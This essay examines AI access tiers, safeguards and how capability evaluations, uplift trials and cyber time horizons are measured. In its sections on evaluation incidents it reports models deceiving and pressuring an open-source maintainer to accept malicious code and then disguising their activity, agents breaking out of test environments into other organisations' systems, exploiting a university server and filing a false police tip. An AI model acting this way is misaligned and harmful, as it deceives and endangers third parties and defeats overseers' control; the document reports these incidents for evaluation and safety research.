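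Anthropic has since narrowed its safeguards. In August it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology, which can be used for good or harm, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. In early tests, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, including 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic considers the safeguards just as robust, according to Help Net Security. If so, many of the earlier blocks did not improve safety. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks, so biologists without special access have a weaker model for much of their work.

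A fallback makes this easier on users, who get an answer from a good model instead of a refusal. It also makes the real gap between tiers smaller than the gap measured in tests where the service simply blocks requests.

### What a substitute does to the argument

The third premise is the one most likely to get weaker with time. Let $r$ be an attacker's success rate with the restricted model, $s$ their rate through the filtered service, and $o$ their rate with the best alternative they can get. The restriction lowers their success rate by

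$$r-\max(s,o).$$

In the invented compression example, the unrestricted system succeeded in 60 of 100 attempts and an ordinary account in 2. If an attacker has no alternative, the restriction prevents 58 successes. If they could use a free model with good tools that would succeed 40 times, the restriction prevents only 20. If the free model would succeed 60 times, the restriction prevents none, but honest customers still face the blocks and the paperwork.

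Mythos probably had no equal substitute in April 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was a step up from earlier frontier models and could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks in controlled tests. Anthropic expected the advantage to be brief, writing that cheap, fast models with powerful cyber capabilities were "around the corner".

By November the evidence was more mixed. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off, which is not a large gap. But an unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it had tried missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. Those missed bugs matter most to someone who needs a flaw that nobody else knows about.

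Kimi K3.1 Pro is a better example than Opus 5.5 of a model that an attacker can freely use, because anyone can download it, while Opus 5.5 has filters too. Kimi did well on one hard hacking test but only about half as well as GPT-6 Astra on another. An attacker who is shut out of the best services therefore has a strong substitute for some tasks and a poor one for others. Access tiers still protect against attacks for which the substitute is poor, but filters do the least good for the trouble they cause on tasks where it is strong.

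A more modest argument for tiers, which holds even after substitutes arrive, is that they give defenders a head start. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey. More than 33,000 of the flaws that the partners and Anthropic found have been rated critical or high severity.

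These numbers are impressive, but they don't show how many of the flaws an older model would have found, and finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. The value of the head start depends on how quickly that happens. Restricting a model for six months is worthwhile only if defenders use the time to repair their software, not just to find more flaws.

### Who should decide who gets in

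Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own rules, but the US government already works with Anthropic to review every organisation that applies for Specialized Access. It also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan reported. In June 2026, OpenAI objected to the idea of government-approved customer lists.

Such lists have drawbacks. A company sees how people use its model and can change a filter or close an account quickly, whereas officials may take weeks to review each name. A list also lets the government decide which firms get the best tools, and it could use that power to reward friends or punish critics. Shevlane suggests that structured access could deny AI to governments that want it for political repression, but a company would struggle to do that if the same government approved its customers.

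But leaving the decision to companies has its own problems. They make money from access, and some of their rules, such as Anthropic's filter against building competing models, protect their business as well as the public. Applicants rejected by Anthropic can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic will judge the new application too.

Shevlane takes the worry about concentrated power seriously but doubts that publishing the weights would solve it. Publication lets everyone use a model without giving anyone a say in how others use it. It also doesn't necessarily help the weak, just as making handcuffs easy to buy would leave the power to arrest people with the police. This is a fair reply to the idea that open release is automatically democratic, but a hosted service doesn't give its users a say either, unless someone outside the company sets the rules.

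Shevlane proposes that governments or independent bodies set standards for access. One version is a central service that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who may use what, which would also help university labs that can't afford to run their own. Shevlane compares government rules on AI access to those on alcohol, where the law sets the drinking age and the shop has to refuse underage customers.

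Public rules could set the requirements for each tier, and an outside body could hear appeals, while companies continued to check individual applicants. That division of work seems better than either a company's sole discretion or a government list, and officials would not need to approve the compression firm by name. It works less well at the top tier, where the question may be whether a particular team should attack a power grid, even as a test. A company can check the team's certificates and registration, but the government is more likely to know whether the team should be allowed to run the test.

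## What a test score describes

Claude Opus 5.5's hacking scores differed greatly between access tiers, yet all of them were correct. A score published under the model's name alone leaves readers to guess which tools, running budget and safeguards applied during the test.

### Two scores under one name

*Stop Reporting System-Level AI Reasoning as Individual Model Capability*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, compares GPT-5.5's score of 41.4% on Humanity's Last Exam with GPT-5.5 Pro's 57.2%. Leaderboards list both as "GPT-5.5", and both have the same weights. Pro uses more inference compute by working on a question several times in parallel, and it also had tools when it scored 57.2%. The paper therefore attributes the 15.8-point gap to the system around the model.

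OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives two more scores, which make it possible to divide the gap:

| | Without tools | With tools | Gain from tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 points |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 43.1% | 57.2% | 14.1 points |
| Gain from Pro | 1.7 points | 5.0 points | |

Tools account for most of the 15.8-point gap, whether they are added before or after Pro. If tools are added first, they contribute 10.8 points and Pro contributes 5.0. If Pro is added first, it contributes 1.7 points and tools contribute 14.1.

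OpenAI labelled its scores "no tools" and "with tools", so the confusion arises when someone copies a score without its label. The models also rank differently with and without tools. Without tools, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 46.9%, ahead of both versions of GPT-5.5. With tools, it scored 54.7%, behind GPT-5.5 Pro. The older GPT-5.4 Pro scored higher than all three with tools, at 58.7%.

The ICML paper examined 26 entries across 11 benchmarks and found that undisclosed combinations of this kind were pervasive. The pilot was small, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is. The paper also sorts systems into four levels of inference complexity and proposes a reporting protocol, SCRP, that accounts for the computing behind each score. The protocol would help, but correcting for computing alone would explain only the smaller part of the GPT-5.5 gap.

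Developers sometimes have good reason to use one version's results in place of another's. OpenAI treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro's, and tests Pro separately where it thinks Pro's parallel computing could matter. Using one version's score for the other seems fair on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, where Pro scores 1.7 points higher. It would be riskier on GeneBench, a test of multi-stage data analysis in genetics, where GPT-5.5 scored 25.0% and Pro 33.2%.

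A combined score can also give a model credit for work that its scaffold did. In an experiment in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a very small model and its scaffold searched for a planted software flaw, and the scaffold did nearly all the work. The paper also cites a study in which one frontier model's pass rate varied about fourfold depending on the scaffold. It recommends reporting the model's contribution separately from the whole system's, and warns that a combined score can also hide errors in the testing code.

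### What evaluators can see

Whether an evaluator can separate these contributions depends on how much the developer lets them see and change. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels for outside evaluators, which are separate from the access tiers that providers offer customers. The table adds the public service for comparison, and its last column shows what each kind of access can support.

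| Access | What evaluators can do | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Public service only | Send requests as a customer would, after release | What that kind of customer can get done |
| AL1, black-box | Test before release, switch filters off, use versions without refusal training, read the model's raw reasoning | That the model can do something, and how much the filters block |
| AL2, grey-box | Also retrain the model on their own data, see the probability of each token, and see how the filters respond | A better estimate of the most the model could do, including after retraining |
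| AL3, white-box | Also inspect and change the model's internal activity, and examine the filters directly | The best available evidence that a capability is absent rather than hidden |

Evaluators also get more information at the higher levels. At AL1, they get the system prompt and a list of tools. AL3 adds the design of the scaffold, full reports of the developer's own tests and a detailed breakdown of the training data. Even AL3 doesn't require the developer to hand over the weights, because evaluators can work through an API or on the developer's premises.

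An evaluator needs more access to explain a model's failure than to confirm its success. A working exploit written through the public service is enough to show that the model can write one. When the model doesn't produce one, the cause could be the weights, a filter, a missing tool or a small budget, and an evaluator with only a customer's account can't tell which. Seeing the model's raw reasoning helps, because it can show whether the model tried and failed or knew the answer and declined to give it.

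Token probabilities help with rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who samples 1,000 replies has a

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{1000} \approx 90\%$$

chance of never seeing it. With access to the probabilities, they can calculate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear. The developer takes a risk in showing them, since outsiders can use these numbers to work out details of the model's design.

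Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is feasible for the leading companies now, but their case for AL3 is more speculative. White-box methods have found hidden behaviour in open models, but as of January 2026 no outside evaluators appeared to have tried them on a closed one. Anyone can inspect an open-weight model's internal activity without permission, though its developer may still keep the training data and internal test reports private.

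Time is often the tighter limit. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but AISI and another evaluator, Apollo, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is enough time to run existing tests, but rarely enough to build a scaffold that suits the model or rerun tests that went wrong. Sometimes evaluators get no early access. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) quotes a British MP's concern over reports that AISI could not test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

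### How filters and rate limits hide a capability

Suppose a model would solve a fraction $s$ of the tasks in a test, but a filter blocks a fraction $q$ of them at random. If the evaluator counts blocked tasks as failures, the measured score is

$$(1-q)\,s.$$

A model that can solve 60% of the tasks scores 42% if a filter blocks 30% of them at random and blocked tasks count as failures. If blocked requests go to a weaker model, the score mixes two models' abilities. Leaving out the blocked tasks doesn't solve the problem either, because real filters don't block at random and the remaining tasks may be easier.

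*FrontierCS 2* (2026), a test of computer science research and development, gives a score of 0 to runs that a provider refuses. The zero is a reasonable measure of what a customer gets but a misleading one of what the model can do. The provider refused only two of Gemini 4 Argon's runs, and the benchmark discloses them, so readers can allow for them.

Rate limits, which cap how many requests an account may make, also weaken a test. If a model fails $n$ independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 failures, this upper limit is about 1%. After ten, it is about 26% ($3/n$ is a poor approximation for so few attempts). An evaluator whose account reaches its limit after ten attempts can therefore learn very little about a serious capability that the model shows only rarely.

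It is a mistake to switch every safeguard off and present the result as a description of the product. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) advises evaluators to reach a system as its users do, with the same tools, memory and filters. This measures deployed capability, which a hospital choosing a chatbot needs to know. Britain's AISI often removes the filters, which gets closer to measuring system capability. That matters to anyone worried about what happens when the filters fail.

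### When search finds the answers

A model with web search may find a test's answer key instead of solving the problem. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked for this on six sets of medical questions, using Tongyi Deep Research, an Alibaba agent that leaves a full record of its searches and the pages it opens.

The study distinguished three kinds of leak. Search results may include sites that host the test, which the study detected by their web addresses. A page may contain the text of a question, which it detected by matching text. Or a page may contain both the question and its answer, which it detected with another language model.

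For nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older medical exam set, the agent opened a page containing the question and its answer. It usually then dropped its own reasoning and adopted the answer it had found. In the main group of these cases, it got 97.5% right. Google's commercial agent, Gemini Deep Research, opened such pages for 60 of 100 questions sampled from another exam set, MedQA.

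Search raised the agent's MedMCQA score from 72.5% to 87.3%. If the leaked questions were of average difficulty, finding their answers would account for about 6 of those 15 points. Leaks mattered much less on 149 medical questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Search raised that score from 15.4% to 24.8%, or 14 more right answers, but Wang and colleagues detected leaked answers for only three questions. Their detector missed about one leak in six when they checked it by hand on another test, so the true number may be slightly higher, but most of the improvement still doesn't seem to come from leaks.

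Wang and colleagues' main result is less convincing. They report that leaks raise scores by up to 4%, which matches the gap between the agent's overall score on Humanity's Last Exam and its score on questions where the search results included no suspect sites. That gap measures the effect of leaks only if both groups of questions are equally hard. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent did worse when suspect sites appeared, probably because it searched more on difficult questions.

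Evaluators can keep an agent from finding test answers through search by using private questions or a search tool that can't reach the answers. Otherwise, they need to keep the agent's search history and check it for leaked answers. Switching search off would also have removed the genuine improvement on Humanity's Last Exam.

### When the service changes but the name stays

A downloaded file of weights stays the same until someone edits it, but a provider can change a hosted service at any time without changing the model's name.

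Anthropic did this openly in August 2026, when it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%. Suppose the old filter blocked 60 of the 100 questions on a biology test, and the model could answer 70% of the questions that got through. With blocked questions counted as failures, the model would have scored 28% in July. The new filter would block only nine questions, so the score would rise to about 64% with no improvement in the model. OpenAI likewise said at GPT-5.5's launch that it would adjust its stricter cyber classifiers over time.

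Outsiders would find an unannounced change harder to spot. They can run the same questions every month, but the scores also vary by chance. With 100 questions and a score near 60%, two monthly results have to differ by about 14 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With 2,000 questions, a 3-point difference is enough. Even then, the tester knows only that something changed, which could be the weights, the system message, a filter or the software that runs the model.

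Keeping to one version of the weights solves part of this problem. The filters can still change, though, and a fixed version doesn't help if the company releases a different one from the one tested. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model can change considerably during a 20-day evaluation before launch.

The same model can also behave differently on different hosts. Many companies may run the same open-weight model, and each can round its weights to save memory, shorten its context window or cap the length of its replies. Closed models can vary too. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 in a research environment and notes that production ChatGPT may give slightly different output in some cases. *FrontierCS 2* records that one scaffold, Pi, set Gemini 4 Argon's output limit to the space left in the context window, so the limit changed during a run.

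Small differences matter more in long tasks. If an agent must get 100 steps right and has a 1% chance of error at each, it finishes 37% of the time. An error rate of 1.5% lowers that to 22%. How a host handles memory can matter even more. The standard ARC-AGI-3 setup lowered GPT-6.2 Astra's scores by discarding its private reasoning. A host's software might do the same to a model it serves, and customers could easily blame the model.

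### The cost of realism

In July 2026, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on simulated computer networks and gave them internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it did this to reproduce the conditions of a capable human attacker and to let the agents download tools. AISI also switched off the developers' cyber filters.

In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

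The maintainer refused the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI attributes the agents' behavior partly to the difficulty of the task and to faulty instructions in some runs, which made the task seem impossible by legitimate means. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, either. But some agents went outside the test even when they had what they needed to solve it properly.

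One agent also left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, explaining how to reuse its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. This matters for the scores as well as safety, because evaluators normally treat separate runs as independent, but these agents were helping each other.

AISI later replayed the episode with changed details. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real person outside the test did not make it attack less often. When researchers asked it directly, the model often agreed that attacking would be harmful, but its raw reasoning often treated the target as simulated. An evaluator who could only ask questions and read the answers would have missed the discrepancy.

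Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic found Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the original run, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. The replays started when the agent was already in trouble, so these percentages don't estimate how often Mythos 5 would attack someone in ordinary use.

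A test that is meant to run without internet access may still have it. In four other incidents, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A published description of those tests would have been wrong about one of their most important conditions. OpenAI reported that its models went further in July, exploiting flaws in shared infrastructure to reach the internet and then getting into other organisations' systems. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) describes this as an attempt to cheat on a cybersecurity test. A model that steals the answers shows some hacking skill, but not necessarily the skill the test was supposed to measure.

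### What tests without the internet miss

In October 2026, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding more unintended actions on real websites. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several. When a university's analysis tool failed, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in the university's server and ran its calculations there. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder while working through example tasks on random web pages. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

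The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic moved some public evaluations offline and stopped running others. Suspending internet access is sensible, but it makes some results less informative. An agent without the web can't look up last week's software release or install a tool that the testers forgot to supply, so its score may understate what a customer with search can do.

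Offline tests can also miss bad behaviour, because a simulated network usually has no open-source maintainer to deceive or police force to mislead. AISI had never before seen a model try to manipulate real people in this way, and it discovered the problem because the model had internet access. Evaluators still shouldn't keep exposing strangers to such tests. The replays suggest that it would be better to simulate people and websites based on past failures, though this would still miss failures that nobody has thought to simulate.

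As a compromise between open internet access and none, evaluators can give agents a saved copy of the web, imitate the replies of outside services, or allow connections only to listed sites. AISI is adding such network controls to its cyber tests, along with monitoring that can stop an action as it happens. Anthropic has built a tool to detect and block unsafe web activity. The tool blocked all the cases Anthropic had reported, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, so this is weak evidence that it would catch a new method.

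### What a usable report would state

Several groups have proposed what evaluators should disclose with a test score. *Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* separates the model, the scaffold and the "world", meaning the workspace and information available to the agent. McFadyen and colleagues want results reported at several token budgets instead of one. Singapore AISI notes that evaluators still have no shared reporting standard for comparing systems in different settings.

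The report below uses the compression example, with invented details. It covers two tests of one model on the same 100 flaws, which the testers planted and never published.

| Item | Test with filters off | Test of the public service |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Version 2.1, fixed by the developer during the test | Sold as version 2.1, not confirmed by the provider |
| Host and access | Developer's API, raw reasoning visible | Developer's public API, ordinary account |
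| Scaffold and tools | Scaffold 1.8 with code execution and a debugger | The same |
| Search | Web pages saved on 1 October 2026 | Provider's live search tool |
| Budget | 10 million tokens per attempt, highest reasoning effort | The same |
| Safeguards | Filters off, refusal training still in the weights | All on, with no fallback to another model |
| Attempts | 100, one for each flaw | 100, one for each flaw |
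| Blocked or refused | 0 | 96 |
| Successes | 60 (95% interval: 50% to 69%) | 2 (95% interval: 1% to 7%) |
| Successes within 1 million tokens | 31 | 1 |
| Dates | 9 to 13 November 2026 | 16 to 20 November 2026 |

An outside tester will not have some of these details and should leave those entries blank, as *FrontierCS 2* does for settings it could not confirm. The number of blocked attempts is especially useful. If the provider loosens its filter in December, the 2% will be out of date, but the 60% will still describe version 2.1 with those tools and that budget.

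## Measuring dangerous capability when the danger depends on access

A success rate of 60%, even with every setting disclosed, measures only what a competent tester got out of a model. How much more dangerous the model makes a user also depends on who they are, how much time and money they have, and what they could do without it.

### What a model knows and what someone can do with it

Suppose a model scores 80% on a written test about laboratory work with viruses. The score measures the model's knowledge, but a government worried about terrorism wants to know, for example, what a recent science graduate with $5,000 and three months could do with the model. The graduate may be unable to use much of the model's knowledge, or a good scaffold may let them do something the model failed to do in the test.

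Developers have usually looked for a model's capability ceiling, the most that anyone could get it to do. Goemans and colleagues think this ceiling is becoming too hard to find, since testers would need huge running budgets and would have to try many scaffolds. They say developers are increasingly adopting a different elicitation standard, which is what an actor with given resources could get from the model in a given time. Developers choose the actor and resources through threat modelling, the study of who might attack and how.

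The new standard is more practical because it gives testers a stopping point. If the actor is a criminal group with $10,000 and a month, testers don't need to pay for a $1 million run. But the standard depends on choosing the right actors, and Goemans and colleagues admit that a developer may not foresee everything people will get out of a model. It also doesn't account for what the group could have done with the same money and time without the model.

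### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift fills that gap by subtracting what the same person could achieve with the best alternative open to them:

$$\text{uplift} = F(W,S,B,A,G,U) - o,$$

where $o$ is the success rate with that alternative, on the same task and with the same time limit.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word implies an improvement, and AI sometimes makes people do worse, in which case the calculated effect is negative. It also notes that safety researchers usually use "uplift" to mean a gain that might add to some risk, while others use it for any gain in performance.

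The numbers in this example are invented. A hosted model scores 80% on a written test, and 30 out of 100 novices who use it complete a harmless practice task. The comparison group has better tools in each successive row.

| What the comparison group can use | Model's test score | Successes with the hosted model | Successes without it | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A library | 80% | 30 | 5 | 25 points |
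| A library and web search | 80% | 30 | 12 | 18 points |
| A library, web search and a free open-weight model | 80% | 30 | 27 | 3 points |

The hosted model is the same in every row, but its uplift falls from 25 points to 3. The low figure doesn't make the last row safe, since 27 novices in 100 can now succeed without the hosted model, up from five in the first row. Low uplift can mean that a model is weak, or that everyone already has something nearly as strong.

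Open-weight models, the free alternative to closed ones, are improving quickly at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute found that in June 2026 GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model it had tested, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months. An uplift figure for a closed model could therefore be badly out of date within a year, even if the model didn't change.

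### Trials with novices

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people the AI, give others the alternative, and compare their results. Three studies did this with novices in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in a real laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used written and coding tasks. The third study is in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanies the open-weight model Beam.

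| Study | People and time | Alternative to the AI | Result with the AI | Result with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, eight weeks | Internet without AI | 5.2% completed the core tasks | 6.6% completed them |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices, up to 13 hours a task | Internet without AI | Over 17% accuracy | About 5% accuracy |
| Reflection | 20 novices, five hours | The open-weight model Kimi K3 | Average score of 0.4 | Average score of 6.6 |

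Active Site randomly assigned participants to two groups. Both could use the internet, but only one could also use AI, and it had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without safety classifiers. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked on five tasks that modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how, and the people who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

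Only four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, so there is no evidence that the models helped novices finish. There were signs of a smaller benefit. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also broke the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, more people completed the step with AI than without it.

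A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. But the main result is also weak evidence against uplift, because the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks. The trial makes a very large benefit unlikely for untrained people using mid-2025 models, but it provides little evidence about anyone else.

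Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect. Novices were about three and a half times as accurate with AI as without it. The paper's headline figure, 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio. The study was only partly randomised. Ten people without science backgrounds alternated between working with and without AI, while 47 people with programming experience mostly did one task each under one condition. The AI group did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On questions about human pathogens, the average score was 0.413 with AI and 0.104 without. Gaps this large are hard to explain by the allocation alone.

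The exception was a virology task for which the researchers gave every participant the key published paper. People without AI scored 0.582, and people with it 0.534. Zhang and colleagues suspect that giving everyone the paper removed most of AI's advantage, because nobody had to find it. If so, the uplift disappeared for the same reason as in the invented table. The result is hard to interpret because the researchers also left out part of the participants' instructions by mistake and the models refused some requests.

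Reflection's trial used a different baseline, Kimi K3, which anyone can already download. It tested whether Beam helps a novice more than Kimi does. Each participant used only their assigned model to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, and an expert graded the plans. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total, so the difference in averages comes mostly from that one score.

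Reflection concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial had no internet-only group, so it can't measure uplift directly, although the many scores of zero suggest that the typical novice got little help. The score of 56 is harder to dismiss. Averages are less useful for judging weapons risk than for judging how a model helps students, because the worry is about the few people who do best, and a trial with ten people per group can't show how common they are.

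Anthropic has used its own older models as a baseline. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of its tests of Mythos Preview, people using that model made an average of 4.3 critical errors in a virology planning task, compared with 6.6 for people using Opus 4.6. None produced a complete plan. But people using Opus 4.5, which is older than Opus 4.6, made only 5.6 errors, so a difference of about one error may be due to chance.

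### Why written tests and practical trials disagree

Before the Active Site trial, OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), whose author helped run the trial. Someone relying on that result would have expected the models to help novices a great deal.

Some of the gap comes from physical skill. A novice has to learn to keep a sample sterile and recognise healthy cells, and both are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work.

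Novices also find it hard to ask the right question or spot a wrong answer. Experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language, so the model gets a good prompt that a novice couldn't have written. In the Active Site trial, the models often gave wrong answers on a task that involved analysing DNA sequences and choosing materials. The AI group asked for materials sooner than the other group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones.

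This problem affects written tasks too. On a set of molecular biology questions, Zhang and colleagues' novices scored 0.253 with AI, while the best model alone scored 0.492. The novices evidently used the models less effectively than a simple testing program did. Humanity's Last Exam was an exception. People with AI scored 0.278 on it, compared with 0.211 for the best model alone, though a few participants had found questions from that test posted online.

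In the laboratory trial, participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, even though total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens per person. Four in ten never uploaded an image, although a photo of a failed experiment would seem an obvious thing to share. It is unclear whether better training would have helped. The review suggests that people with some university biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask better questions. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign of this, but nearly all their participants were beginners, so they had little chance of finding it.

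Small weaknesses add up over a long process for people, as they do for agents. A model that helps with nine steps and gives a wrong answer on the tenth may not help anyone finish, but it would still score 90% on a written test with one mark per question.

Written tests are still useful. They are cheap and quick to run, and a low score is good evidence that a model can't teach someone the material. A high score is much weaker evidence of danger. Beam came first among 13 open-weight models on a test of laboratory knowledge about human pathogens, scoring 61% while experts scored 31%, yet nine of its ten users scored zero in Reflection's trial.

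### Hacking and the time horizon

In hacking, an AI agent that can run commands can do the practical work without a skilled person, so testing the agent alone comes closer to measuring the real danger. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the institute's measure of this capability, the cyber time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability.

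AISI first estimates how long an expert would need for each task. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. A model then tries the tasks in a simple scaffold, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Longer tasks are generally harder, so AISI estimates the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

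A common way to make such an estimate is to fit a curve to the success rate $p$ for tasks that take an expert time $t$:

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-c\ln t)}}, \qquad \ln t_{80}=\frac{a-\ln 4}{c}.$$

Here $a$ reflects the model's overall ability, $c$ is how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer, and $t_{80}$ is the 80% time horizon. The method only works if the model fails some tasks. If it solves almost everything at every length, the data show no fall in success, so $c$ is close to zero and the estimate of $t_{80}$ becomes implausibly large or undefined.

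AISI's measure more or less fails when the token limit is removed, because it has too few long tasks. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of those six every time with the limit, and all six every time without it. Mythos Preview solved all six every time even with the limit, so the measure was already close to failing.

The limit of 2.5 million tokens makes models from different years comparable, and it let AISI estimate in February 2026 that the time horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. But it also makes the measured time horizon much shorter. At Fable 5.2's prices and with the caching assumed earlier, that many tokens cost about $3, and few serious attackers would spend so little. The measure is therefore better suited to tracking progress than to estimating what an attacker can do.

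Lyptus Research, a safety research company, ran a similar test and raised the limit from 2 to 10 million tokens. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, this increased GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon, the length of task it could complete with a 50% success rate, from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. Lyptus found that time horizons had been doubling every 5.7 months, so raising the limit had about the same effect as ten months of progress. The measured trend may also understate the rate of progress, because a fixed limit holds back the newest models most.

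AISI has since run harder tests with larger budgets. In December 2026 it published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in every run they completed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the limit in the time-horizon tests, and cost $168.

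This shows what the models can do with their safeguards disabled and nobody defending the network. A configuration error also gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. But a larger budget, a better scaffold or a human guide could improve the results, which AISI calls "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

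AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker, so there is no uplift figure for Zero Energy. The uplift would probably vary a lot between attackers. Someone who knows nothing about hacking has almost no chance against such a network, so nearly all of the model's success rate would count as uplift for them. A team of experts might succeed without the model, which would mainly save them time and money.

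### How companies set thresholds

AI companies use this kind of evidence to decide when a model needs stronger protection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 applies two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts that a well-resourced team would need to develop new weapons of this kind.

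Both definitions refer to particular actors and what they lack, which is close to the standard that Goemans and colleagues describe. Neither sets a threshold for a significant success rate or uplift. Anthropic instead makes a judgement based on written tests, expert ratings and exercises with people. In the chemistry exercise, two experts thought the model about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it zero for uplift, so the three ratings provide little basis for any threshold.

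For CB-2, Anthropic also organised an exercise on a defensive problem, protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Two teams had a specialist in plant disease and three had a general microbiologist, and all five worked with experts in using AI. The graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but no team worked without it to test this.

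Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 because it rarely has new ideas, shows poor strategic judgement, and makes mistakes that only an expert would catch. This is defensible, but a threshold based on replacing an expert can miss a model that makes existing experts much more productive. Anthropic also placed the earlier Mythos 5 below CB-2, but called that judgement much less clear than for previous models and wrote that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

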